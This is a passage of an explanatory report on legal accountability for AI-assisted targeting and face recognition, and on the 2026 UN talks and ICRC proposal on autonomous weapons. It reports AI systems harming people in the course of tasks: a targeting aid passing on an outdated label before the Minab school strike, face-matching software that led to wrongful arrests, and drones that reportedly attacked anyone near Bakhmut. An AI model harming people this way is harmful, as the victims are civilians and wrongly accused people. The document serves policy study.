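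The families of those killed on Flight 655 also sued in American courts, bringing claims against the US government and companies that had worked on the ship's Aegis combat system. A federal appeals court rejected both sets of claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992), because the law shields the government from claims over combat and the judges extended that protection to the companies. Courts have since disagreed about how far that protection extends. Contractors may also have a defence under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them and the company disclosed the dangers it knew about. If families from Minab sued Palantir, they would have to overcome these defences before they could obtain evidence of a defect.

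Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposed a different remedy in *War Torts* (2016). States would be strictly liable for serious violations of humanitarian law by their autonomous weapons, so victims would not have to prove that anyone was at fault. She later extended the idea to civilian harm in war more generally, even from lawful attacks. That broader version would cover Minab, where the weapon was an ordinary missile and the AI was in the decision-support software.

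A 1972 treaty provides a precedent for strict liability between states. It requires a country that launches a spacecraft to pay for any damage the craft causes on the ground, even if no one was careless. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million. But satellites rarely cause such damage, while a state at war could owe money for thousands of deaths, so powerful states have little reason to agree to Crootof's plan. Some would also object that an enemy could hide among civilians and then collect compensation for their deaths.

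Payment alone may not change much either. Families of the Flight 655 victims received $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each of the others. At those rates, 156 deaths would cost between $23 million and $47 million, roughly the price of 12 to 23 Tomahawks at $2 million each. The money would matter greatly to the families but is too little to make the Pentagon plan a war differently.

### Why Robert Williams got a remedy

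In October 2018 a man stole watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. Police sent a still from the security video to the Michigan State Police, whose software returned a list of possible matches. An old driving-licence photograph of Robert Williams, a Black man from a nearby suburb, was ninth on the list, but the examiner considered it the best match. A detective then showed a photo line-up that included Williams to a security contractor, who chose him although she had only watched the video and had not witnessed the theft in person.

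Officers arrested him in front of his wife and young daughters in January 2020 and detained him for about 30 hours. He held the image from the shop next to his face to show that it showed someone else. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

There was no responsibility gap in Williams's case. Police should have expected the software's error. Detroit's police chief, James Craig, said in 2020 that the technology, if used alone, would misidentify people about 96 percent of the time. The detective could have checked where Williams was that day, or found a witness who had actually seen the thief.

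Williams sued in 2021, and the city settled in June 2024. It agreed to adopt the limits on arrests and line-ups described earlier, train its officers, and audit past cases in which police had used face recognition to get an arrest warrant. A federal court could enforce the agreement for four years.

Civil law worked for Williams for reasons that do not apply to Minab. An American statute, Section 1983, lets people sue state and local officials who violate their constitutional rights, and a city can be liable if its own policies or poor training caused the violation. Williams had to show that police lacked good grounds to arrest him, not that anyone meant to arrest an innocent man. The lawsuit also gave his lawyers access to the search results, the line-up and the department's rules, whereas a parent in Minab has no comparable right to see what the targeting cell saw on its screen.

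The remedy was slow, though, and police made similar mistakes while Robert Williams waited. In February 2023, nearly two years after he filed his lawsuit, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after a face search and a photo line-up. She was eight months pregnant, and the victim had not described a pregnant woman. In April 2025 New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who was about 20 centimetres taller and 30 kilograms heavier than the suspect. By January 2025 The Washington Post had identified eight wrongful arrests in the United States after face matches, and found that ordinary checks could have ruled out most of the suspects.

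These are only the known cases. Someone who pleads guilty to avoid a longer sentence may never learn that the case began with a software match.

Suing is also harder than the Detroit settlement might suggest. If a witness picks the suspect from a line-up, police can argue that they had good grounds for the arrest, even if the witness repeated the software's mistake. Section 1983 generally does not cover federal agents, so people whom immigration officers detain after a wrong match from Mobile Fortify have weaker legal options than Williams did.

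### Records, disclosure and outside investigators

A useful log would record more than the final approval. For a strike like the one on Minab, it would include the source and date of the label on the building, the age of the newest image, any warnings, what the software recommended, which version was running, and how long each person looked at the case. It should show what staff could see at the time, because someone may correct the database afterwards. A police log would keep the original image, the full list of candidates and their scores, and the examiner's reason for choosing one. These records let an investigator distinguish a reviewer who ignored a warning from one who never received it. They also protect junior staff from being blamed for a decision made above them.

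Logs help only if the right people can see them. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled, in *State v. Arteaga*, that a robbery suspect was entitled to details of the face-recognition search that had led police to him. Without these details, a defence lawyer cannot check whether the software ranked another person higher. The military has a stronger reason than the police to withhold some details, since an enemy could learn how American intelligence finds its targets. But the Pentagon could explain that an old database entry caused a strike, and why nobody corrected it, without publishing its satellite images. It released a detailed report on the Kunduz strike with the sensitive parts removed.

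Investigators also need to be independent. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* describes the investigation that began in March as independent and says it included interviews with people involved in the strike. But the Defense Department still decides when to publish the findings, which could embarrass the officials who cut the civilian-harm staff and encouraged faster targeting.

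Civil aviation has a better model. The US National Transportation Safety Board is separate from both the airlines and their regulator, and it normally publishes its findings. Lawyers cannot use its conclusion about the cause of a crash as evidence in a claim for damages, which makes it easier for the board to focus on preventing the next crash. A military equivalent would need staff with security clearances, the power to demand logs from contractors, and a legal deadline for an unclassified report. Prosecutors could run a separate inquiry, since the right to remain silent makes it hard for one investigation both to punish people and to learn everything they know.

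Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a human or a machine decides. He also said that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so suppliers don't build them. One such feature could flag any target whose last confirmed image is more than a year old and require a fresh check before approval. If the reports about Minab are correct, that might have saved the school.

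## What have states agreed at the United Nations?

States have agreed on a detailed text about autonomous weapons, but not on whether to make it legally binding. An expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties, adopted the text on 4 September 2026. It defines these weapons and lists rules and precautions for their use. In November the parties gave the group two more years to turn the text into an "instrument", which could be a binding protocol or a set of voluntary guidelines. Most governments wanted to start negotiating a treaty, but Russia and the United States opposed this, and under the CCW's rules one objection is enough to block a decision.

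### How one state can stop 127

The CCW dates from 1980. Most of its limits on weapons are in separate protocols, each covering one kind of weapon, such as blinding lasers. The parties adopt protocols and other decisions by consensus. The chair asks whether anyone objects, and the text passes if nobody does. A government that dislikes a text can let it pass in silence or read its own interpretation into the record. But if any of the 128 parties objects, the text fails.

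Observers, including the ICRC, campaign groups and states outside the convention, can comment but cannot block anything. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, describes an online meeting that the expert group's chair held for them in January 2026.

A protocol binds only the states that formally accept it, so Russia could allow one to be adopted and never join. It still has reasons to object, because a protocol can change what other countries are willing to buy and sell, and critics can cite it as a standard even against states that have not joined.

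The CCW has produced little new law in recent decades. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) cites a statement in The Guardian that the convention has passed no new law regulating weapons for 30 years. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) dates the latest protocol to 2003. Both can be right because the 2003 protocol mainly covers clearing unexploded munitions after a war, and the last new restrictions on weapons themselves, on blinding lasers and mines, date from 1995 and 1996.

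### From 2013 to the vote of October 2026

In November 2013 the CCW's parties agreed to discuss lethal autonomous weapons, and informal meetings began the next year. The Fifth Review Conference decided in 2016 to set up the Group of Governmental Experts, according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2025). In 2019 the parties endorsed the group's guiding principles, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The principles affirm that humanitarian law applies fully to such weapons and that people remain responsible for using them, but they do not ban any weapon. At the next Review Conference, in 2021, the parties could not agree to negotiate a treaty.

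In 2023 states gave the group the new task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Elements are building blocks, and an instrument can be a treaty or a voluntary declaration, so governments could work on the same text while disagreeing about its purpose. Most of the later argument has been about whether to give up that ambiguity.

In October 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC, Mirjana Spoljaric, asked states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026, a deadline that states will miss. They renewed their appeal in August 2026. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes the warning that "we are now dangerously close to crossing a moral red line".

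The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no single state can block its resolutions, but they do not bind anyone. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023:

| Year | For | Against | Abstained | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | For |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | For |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against |

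Overall support has hardly moved, but the United States has changed sides. In 2026 it voted against with Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel.

The resolutions have become more direct. In resolution 80/57, from 2025, the UN General Assembly asked the CCW's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". According to Løvold, the 2026 text calls on them to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Neither phrase requires the instrument to be binding, so the 163 votes overstate support for a treaty. A better guide is a count by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots during the November conference, reported in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. However, Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

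### The definition

The expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) spent 30 days in formal meetings between 2024 and 2026, working from a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December 2025, was the current draft when the final year began. UNODA (2026) lists two later versions of the draft report and then the final one, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

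The December draft defined a lethal autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. The adopted definition covers weapons and components that, "operating together", are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" and of doing so "in a way that results in loss of life".

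The last phrase looks like a loophole. In December, loss of life came up only in a side note, under which a weapon still counted if someone used it just to damage objects or injure people. With loss of life in the main definition, an army might argue that its munition is meant to destroy radars and that any deaths are incidental. In den Bosch tried to rule this out before the group adopted the text. According to a United Nations transcript of 4 September, he said that "is capable of" applies to everything after it, and that the group had considered definitions based on a system's purpose or primary function but had not adopted them. On that reading, the definition covers a munition that targets radars if it can kill the crew, but not a system that can only jam a radar.

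Because the adopted text defines weapons by capability, a weapon with both manual and automatic modes, such as a Patriot battery, seems to count as a lethal autonomous weapon whichever mode its crew has chosen. This makes an inventory easier to draw up, but it also puts many familiar defensive weapons in the same category as the drones in Zaporizhzhia. Governments will resist strict rules for a category that includes the guns on their ships. The text allows the definition to be changed later.

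In den Bosch also explained that people have chosen the target if they pick out a "specific group of targets", such as a particular enemy formation, when planning the attack. If they give the weapon only a category and it selects the objects that fit, the weapon has chosen the target and the definition covers it. The American directive makes much the same distinction. The distinction is harder to apply to groups that change. A commander might designate a column of trucks on a road, and an ambulance and two families in cars might join it before the munition arrives.

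Aurel Sari, an international lawyer, thinks the adopted definition is too loose in another way. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), he compares "functionally integrated" with "operating together". A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the two are not functionally integrated, though they could still be said to operate together. The problem is greater in a network where one sensor finds a target, a second confirms it and any of several launchers may attack, because the combination that makes up the "weapon" can change from one attack to the next. The word "capable" widens the definition further. Sari suggests that states might have to conduct weapons reviews of sensors and software just because they could feed data to a weapon.

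In den Bosch told the group that the new words meant the same as the old ones and avoided terms that delegations understood differently. Sari's argument is stronger, since components can easily work together without anyone having designed them to. A broad reading might even help, because software that ranks targets mostly escapes review today, and some of it would be reviewed wherever it can pass targets to an autonomous weapon. But it would be strange to extend the law that far by accident, and a government that objects can say that nobody agreed to it.

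### Judgement, control and the off switch

The December draft said that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the use and effects of these weapons lawful. In September, both In den Bosch and the Turkish delegate described the text as referring to "control and human judgment". The transcripts are automatic, but the two speakers used the same phrase on different days, which suggests that "context-appropriate" had been removed and "control" now came first. If so, "human" now describes only the judgement, and a government could argue that software may exercise the control. UNODA's list of events for the September session includes a discussion of "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'", so some groups had already noticed how far the language had moved from meaningful human control.

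Türkiye put on record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. The first point would leave the phrase with very little effect, but the second is reasonable because a ship's gun could not work under constant control. Russia, which holds a similar view, told a preparatory meeting in September that human control matters but that each state should decide on its form, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

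The December draft was more specific about how to exercise control. Among other things, it said that states should:

- make sure that those responsible can anticipate and control the weapon's effects, including by limiting the types of target, duration, area and number of attacks;
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention;
- make sure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself;
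- keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against "military objects".

The "or" in the third measure weakens it considerably. A drone with no antenna, like those in Zaporizhzhia, could comply if it carried a timer that destroyed it after ten minutes. The timer would limit the danger, but nobody could use it to stop the drone from hitting a bus in the fifth minute. In den Bosch did not mention deactivation when he explained his September revisions, and his summary of the adopted report refers only to "relevant measures" for exercising control. Even if the measure survived unchanged, it would not bind states, because it is worded as something they "should" do.

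The group's 2023 report had already asked states to limit targets, duration, area and scale where necessary. The day before adoption, In den Bosch described one measure, apparently the one on these limits, as "in essence" the 2023 language with some clarification, according to the United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Neither version sets a numerical limit, so a six-minute search and a two-hour search could both count as limited.

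Türkiye also interpreted the rule about a weapon changing its own mission as allowing the weapon to act by itself within limits that a person approved earlier, including to navigate and protect itself. Flying around a storm would clearly be acceptable. Self-protection is more troubling, because a drone allowed to attack whatever threatens it could choose targets that its operator never considered.

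The last measure in the list could have mattered most. Read literally, "military objects" excludes people, so the quadcopters that reportedly attacked any soldier they found near Bakhmut would have violated that measure.

### Bias, accountability and the missing paragraph

The December draft asked states to reduce unintended bias in these systems, including in their data, and separately to reduce automation bias. Both requests were qualified by "as much as possible". The text still included some language on bias the day before adoption, when Armenia's delegate welcomed it. This language gives governments a duty to try to reduce bias but sets no test of success, such as showing in exercises that reviewers catch a certain share of planted mistakes.

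The December draft said that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines" and that states "must" ensure that individuals are accountable for using these weapons. It also said states must have effective internal mechanisms to investigate possible violations. In den Bosch shortened one of the accountability paragraphs in September so that it would not be "dictating or interfering in internal matters". The adopted report still covers responsibility and accountability. But even the December draft required only an internal investigation. The Pentagon's inquiry into the school in Minab is an internal investigation, and the draft would not have obliged the Pentagon to publish its findings.

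A paragraph in the December draft said that states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, except for small numbers used in training and in developing countermeasures. In den Bosch deleted it. He explained that some delegations would not accept "shall", because it is treaty language, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already had. He suggested that the paragraph could return in future negotiations. Austria and Brazil said they regretted the deletion, and Armenia said it would have liked the text to cover transfers.

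Both objections to the wording make sense, but deleting the paragraph left a serious gap. The December draft also prohibited the use of such weapons, and the adopted report keeps prohibitions based on existing law. Without the deleted paragraph, however, the agreed text includes no call for governments to refrain from building a weapon that nobody could lawfully use, or from selling it to a country that would use it anyway. Where weapons reviews and export laws exist, they may prevent some of these cases.

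### Consensus on what?

Several governments explained how they interpreted the text. Türkiye said that "must" in the text refers only to duties each state already has. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, so it would not treat the paragraph on weapons reviews as a new duty for itself. It called the text a "technical reference" and said the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

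Austria's delegate told the September preparatory meeting that the outcome was "quite below our expectations" and complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. But Austria called the agreed elements a solid basis and urged the parties to negotiate a protocol from them. The day before adoption, Switzerland had described the draft as the minimum it needed to move forward.

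Governments agreed on the wording but disagreed about whether it added anything to the law. The text still has some value. Before 2026 the group had no common definition of the weapons it had been discussing for a decade, and now Russia, the United States, China and Austria have all let one pass. The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) reports that the Dutch government called the text a significant breakthrough. That is a fair description of the definition but a less convincing one of the rules on use, because a state that accepts Türkiye's interpretation would not have to change anything it does.

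The report also recommended that the parties, at the Review Conference in November, endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions" and decide by consensus what the group would do next.

### The Review Conference

The group's mandate was about to expire, so the parties had to agree on a new one or stop. In August Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states, 66 of them CCW parties, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. In October seven states proposed the most ambitious mandate. They were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, then offered a slower version. Løvold gives the details of both, which the table compares with the mandates that the parties actually adopted:

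| Mandate | Task | Timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted in 2023 | Formulate elements of an instrument | 30 days of meetings, 2024–2026 |
| Seven-state proposal | Negotiate a protocol | 25 days of meetings, draft in 2027 |
| Schialer's proposal | Negotiate a protocol | 15 days a year, draft by 2028 |
| Adopted in November 2026 | "Elaborate" an instrument, legal form undecided | 2027 and 2028 |

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and, at the end, refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. Bot Mutiny, citing The Guardian, says the last session ran through the night until just before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

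Russia had said in September that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, that autonomous weapons had big humanitarian advantages, and that the expert group should remain "a forum for discussions". The United States preferred voluntary norms, according to Jurist. In March, a Reuters report carried by bdnews24 (2026) had listed both countries among those that consider existing law sufficient.

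The accounts differ on who was to blame: the Guardian's report stresses Russia's objections, while Jurist and the headline of Løvold's article name both Russia and the United States. All three are consistent with Russia having objected most openly. But this is little evidence of what the United States would have done if Russia had given way, because under a consensus rule a second opponent can stay quiet while the first objects.

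### Collapse or progress?

Press descriptions of the outcome differ. The Guardian wrote that the talks had collapsed. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP in the New Indian Express, presented the same decision as an opening. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) is more accurate.

From 2024 to 2026 the group's mandate was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". Its new mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", so it must now draft a complete document instead of parts of one, and it has two years to do so. This is progress, and "collapse" is the wrong word for the conference that adopted the new mandate. But there has been no progress on the document's legal force. Jurist reports that the parties will decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding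 framework only when the drafting is finished.

The Swiss government, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the conference, defended the result. Its foreign ministry called it "a significant step forward", as quoted in the headline of Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026). Jurist reports that Switzerland also argued that the consensus rule made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. That is true, but it only explains why the result was weak and doesn't show that it was good.

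The ICRC (2026) said it regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on the risks of AI, called the outcome "an empty agreement that will drag out discussions for years". Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had said that states should reject any mandate aimed at less than a protocol as a "meaningless waste of resources". States that favoured a treaty still accepted such a mandate. Their alternative was probably no mandate at all, which would have left the group without work and the September text without a next step. That outcome was more acceptable to Russia than to Austria, which gave Russia more bargaining power.

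The same rule will apply again in 2027 and 2028, so a single state can block the instrument's wording within the group and later block a decision to make it binding. Even if the parties adopt a protocol, it will take time to become law, because a CCW protocol comes into force six months after 20 states have accepted it. The protocol on blinding lasers took almost three years from adoption to entry into force, and the 2003 protocol took three. At that pace, a protocol adopted at the end of 2028 would apply from about the end of 2031, and only to the states that had joined.

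### Leaving the CCW

States that want a treaty could negotiate it outside the CCW. After the CCW's parties failed to agree on a ban on anti-personnel landmines, a group of governments negotiated one separately and signed it in 1997. Governments did the same for cluster munitions in 2008, and in both cases they went ahead without waiting for the major military powers that opposed a ban.

When states can't reach consensus elsewhere, they can take a treaty to the General Assembly, which decides by vote. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference that worked by consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly a few days later, and 154 states voted for it. The Assembly has also discussed autonomous weapons outside the CCW, at consultations in New York in May 2025.

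Russia told the September preparatory meeting that using any other forum would be "counterproductive", and Britain called the CCW "uniquely suited" to the subject. Belgium, one of the seven states behind the ambitious proposal, warned in October that failing to adopt a treaty mandate would "significantly weaken" confidence in the convention, and the parties then did not adopt one. But the new mandate they did agree on gives hesitant governments a reason to stay with the CCW, since they can say until the end of 2028 that it is still working on a text.

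## Would a treaty on autonomous weapons help?

A treaty would probably help most by banning autonomous weapons that target people, because few armies have used them yet. The leading proposal, from the ICRC, would ban them and restrict other autonomous weapons, but it would not cover target-ranking software such as Lavender. Compliance would be hard to check, and Russia and the United States might never join. Earlier weapons treaties have had mixed results. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers has largely held, but five European countries left the 1997 landmine treaty in 2025 and 2026.

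### Two bans and a set of restrictions

The ICRC's first proposal is to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons. In its 2024 *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General*, the ICRC says a user must be able to understand, predict and explain what will make the weapon attack, and to predict and limit its effects. A weapon whose software keeps learning after launch would probably fail this test.

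Much would depend on how the treaty defined "explain". Engineers can rarely say why a neural network labelled a particular image a tank, so a treaty that required this would ban almost every drone that recognises targets by camera. If it only required users to know which objects trigger an attack and how often the software is wrong, a well-tested network that does not change after launch could pass. The ICRC's emphasis on triggers suggests that it intends this looser test.

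The ICRC would also ban any autonomous weapon that is set off by a person's presence, approach or touch, or whose target profile represents a person. Both bans would cover making, stockpiling, selling and using such weapons.

All other autonomous weapons would remain legal within limits. They could attack only "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. A bus carrying troops would not qualify, because its use can change. Users would have to limit the area, duration and number of attacks. As far as feasible, someone would have to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off in time. A weapon that nobody can switch off would need a way to destroy or neutralise itself, and a backup such as a battery that runs out.

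The UN expert group's December 2025 draft included much the same limit on targets, but its July 2026 draft did not. In August the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to restore that limit and to add the ban on targeting people.

The proposal would treat four familiar examples very differently:

| Example | Under the ICRC's proposal | Main condition |
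|---|---|---|
| A ship's missile defence | Legal | The crew supervise it and keep civilians out of its line of fire |
| A drone that searches for tanks | Legal within limits | A short search in a small area away from civilians |
| A drone that hunts individuals | Illegal | None |
| A program that ranks targets | Outside the treaty | A person chooses the target |

Using the ship's gun could still break the rules in some places. The 2024 submission would have users avoid concentrations of civilians, but the ICRC's 2026 position paper would allow autonomous weapons only where no civilians are present. Under the stricter rule, a crew could not switch on their ship's automatic mode beneath a busy air corridor like the one Iran Air Flight 655 was using.

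The anti-tank drone may kill the tank's crew, but its target profile describes a tank and not a person. It would probably not detect that the crew had climbed out and were standing beside the tank with their hands up, so some risk to legally protected people would remain. The treaty would not apply if a pilot picked out the tank and the software only followed it.

The ban on hunting people would cover the quadcopters that reportedly attacked everyone they found near Bakhmut. It also seems to cover a drone that carries a photograph of one wanted man. That drone might fall outside the definition the UN group adopted in September, because a government could argue that a person had already chosen the target.

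### Does existing law already do this?

Russia and the United States argue that existing law is enough. According to a United Nations transcript, the American delegate in Geneva asked in September 2026 for more work on how that law applies to autonomous weapons, and for states to share their practices voluntarily. This position has some merit, because the law already forbids weapons that nobody can aim at a military target, and the ICRC accepts that a rigorous weapons review should already lead to many of the limits the ICRC proposes.

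But governments disagree about what the law requires, including what counts as one attack. Suppose a munition destroys ten radars in an hour, and one of them stands beside a clinic. If each strike is a separate attack, the commander must weigh the expected deaths at the clinic against the value of destroying one radar, but if all ten strikes are a single attack, the commander can weigh those deaths against the value of destroying all ten. The ICRC treats each strike as an attack that begins when someone activates the weapon, though it lets commanders consider how related strikes serve a common aim, such as breaking an air-defence system. A treaty could settle the question, whereas voluntary exchanges might only reveal how far apart governments are. Austria warned the September meeting about "a myriad of national approaches".

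The ban on targeting people would go beyond existing law, which allows soldiers to attack enemy soldiers. An army could argue that an autonomous drone is lawful on a stretch of front that every civilian left years ago. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic case of using such a weapon against people without a serious risk of violations, because anyone there may be wounded or surrender at any moment. This risk is a good reason to adopt the ban, but it doesn't show that existing law already contains one.

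### Is it wrong for a machine to kill a person?

Some people would oppose autonomous weapons even if the weapons made fewer mistakes than soldiers. The ICRC argues that killing people "based on a machine process" undermines the attacker's human agency and the victim's dignity. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on executions, argued in 2013 that a person should have to weigh the loss of each life, and that machines, which have no morality and cannot die, should not have the power of life and death.

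Following this principle can lead to more civilian deaths. Suppose that piloted drones kill ten civilians in every hundred strikes and autonomous ones kill five. Anyone who thinks that killing by machine is always wrong must prefer the piloted drones, although five more civilians will die. It is also unclear why killing people with an autonomous drone would violate their dignity if killing them with artillery does not, since a crew that shells a map reference doesn't consider the people there individually either. In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019), the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey advised campaigners not to rely mainly on dignity.

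Opponents of autonomous weapons have a firmer argument in the risk that these weapons will kill people who are trying to surrender. In May 2023 a Russian soldier near Bakhmut gestured to the camera of a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to give up, and its pilots guided him to their lines. A quadcopter set to attack everyone in the area would have killed him. This objection doesn't depend on any theory of dignity, though it would weaken if software could recognise surrender, which engineers may one day achieve.

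States have often protected people more strictly than objects without agreeing on a philosophical reason. They banned anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines, and lasers designed to blind people but not lasers that damage equipment. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would follow the same pattern.

### Would autonomous weapons be more precise?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot does not need to shoot first to protect itself, feels no anger, and can combine information from many sensors before it fires. Arkin thought robots only had to behave better than people, not perfectly, and he cited a US Army survey from the Iraq War in which about one in ten soldiers and marines admitted to mistreating civilians or damaging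 their property unnecessarily.

Arkin compared autonomous weapons with soldiers in danger. Today the usual alternative to an autonomous drone is a piloted one, whose pilot may be many kilometres from the target and can wait before attacking. Nobody has published a comparison of the two from a real war.

The ICRC replies that civilians have not fared better in the most technologically advanced recent wars, which have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation". This is weak evidence against Arkin, because people approved most of the strikes in those wars, often under permissive rules. A better point in the ICRC's position paper is that enemies hack, deceive and obstruct weapons, so a weapon is likely to be less reliable in war than on a test range.

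Arkin's claim is most plausible for targets such as warships and radars, which autonomous weapons could still attack under the ICRC's proposal. To attack people lawfully, software would have to distinguish a fighter from a farmer with a rifle, and a wounded man reaching for a bandage from one reaching for a grenade. AI is improving quickly, so software may eventually manage this. If it did, a permanent ban could lead to more civilian deaths. A treaty could therefore let members reconsider the ban every five years, using independent trials that compare the software with human pilots.

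### Can anyone check the software?

Inspectors can count missile silos, but they can't tell from the outside whether a drone needs a pilot's approval to fire. On the day of an inspection, an army could install software that requires approval, then replace it that evening. It could also keep the autonomous version in storage and load it onto 10,000 drones in the first week of a war.

This is a weakness, though other weapons treaties work with little verification. The laser ban has no inspection system. It too depends on what a device is for, because it covers lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently but not rangefinders that might do so by accident. The landmine treaty relies mainly on its members' annual reports and on outside researchers.

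Rules about hardware are easier to check. The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions exempts weapons that, among other things, contain fewer than ten submunitions, each able to detect a single object and to destroy and deactivate itself. An expert can check much of this by taking a weapon apart. A treaty on autonomous weapons could similarly require a receiver for abort commands or a self-destruct timer, and could limit how long the timer runs. A 1907 treaty that the ICRC cites as a precedent requires drifting naval mines to become harmless within an hour after the user loses control of them.

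Wreckage can also provide evidence, as it did in Zaporizhzhia. A drone with no antenna or cable, but with code for recognising people, would strongly suggest a violation. Wreckage with an antenna would be much weaker evidence, because a pilot may or may not have approved the attack. To show that a pilot had approved it, a government would need tamper-proof records of each decision. It might agree to show investigators the record of one disputed strike, even if it would never open all its wartime files.

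Even without reliable inspections, a ban would make it harder to advertise these weapons, sell them openly or train with them. That could slow their spread, especially to armies that buy their drones abroad.

### What the laser and landmine bans achieved

The ban on blinding lasers, a protocol to the CCW, is the most encouraging precedent. States agreed on it in 1995, before any army had made wide use of such weapons. The threat was real, since a Chinese company was already advertising a blinding laser and the United States had cancelled a rifle-mounted laser shortly before. China, Russia and eventually the United States accepted the ban.

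States gave up little by banning blinding lasers, because armies can still shoot enemy soldiers and use lasers to aim at them. Autonomous weapons are more valuable, and several types have been in service for decades. The laser precedent therefore supports a ban on autonomous weapons that target people better than it supports restrictions on other autonomous weapons. There are still few reports of autonomous attacks on people, and in mid-2026 Ukraine, which had perhaps the strongest reason to use these weapons, still had its own rule against fully autonomous targeting of people.

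Landmines are an example of restrictions coming before a ban. States restricted mines through the CCW in 1980 and tightened the rules in 1996, requiring fencing and monitoring and limiting how long some mines stay active. Most governments still thought these rules were inadequate for anti-personnel mines. In December 1997, 122 countries signed a complete ban on them outside the CCW, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) reports that the treaty had 166 members by late 2025, with 31 states outside it.

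The ICRC describes a "vast decrease in mine victims" since then. The treaty also seems to have influenced some states that never joined. In the three decades after the 1991 Gulf War, American forces are known to have used anti-personnel mines only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. But in 2024 the United States agreed to send such mines to Ukraine, a member of the treaty.

People in other non-member countries benefited less. Landmine Monitor found that Russia and Myanmar, both outside the treaty, had used anti-personnel mines extensively. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the high total mainly to Myanmar and Syria.

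A treaty is weakest where its members expect an attack from a state that has not joined. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the landmine treaty, and Poland's withdrawal took effect last, on 20 February 2026. According to Zaghloul's *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push* (2026), Finland plans to buy a million mines, about as many as it once destroyed, for €100 million. Production is to begin in 2028. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, a study from Sweden's defence research agency, FOI, attributes Finland's reversal above all to what the war in Ukraine revealed about Russian strategy and tactics.

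The treaty still affects Finland. The same study expects difficulties when Finnish and Swedish troops operate together, because Sweden remains a member and interprets its duties strictly. The United States could face similar difficulties if other NATO countries joined a treaty on autonomous weapons.

### Would a treaty matter without the major powers?

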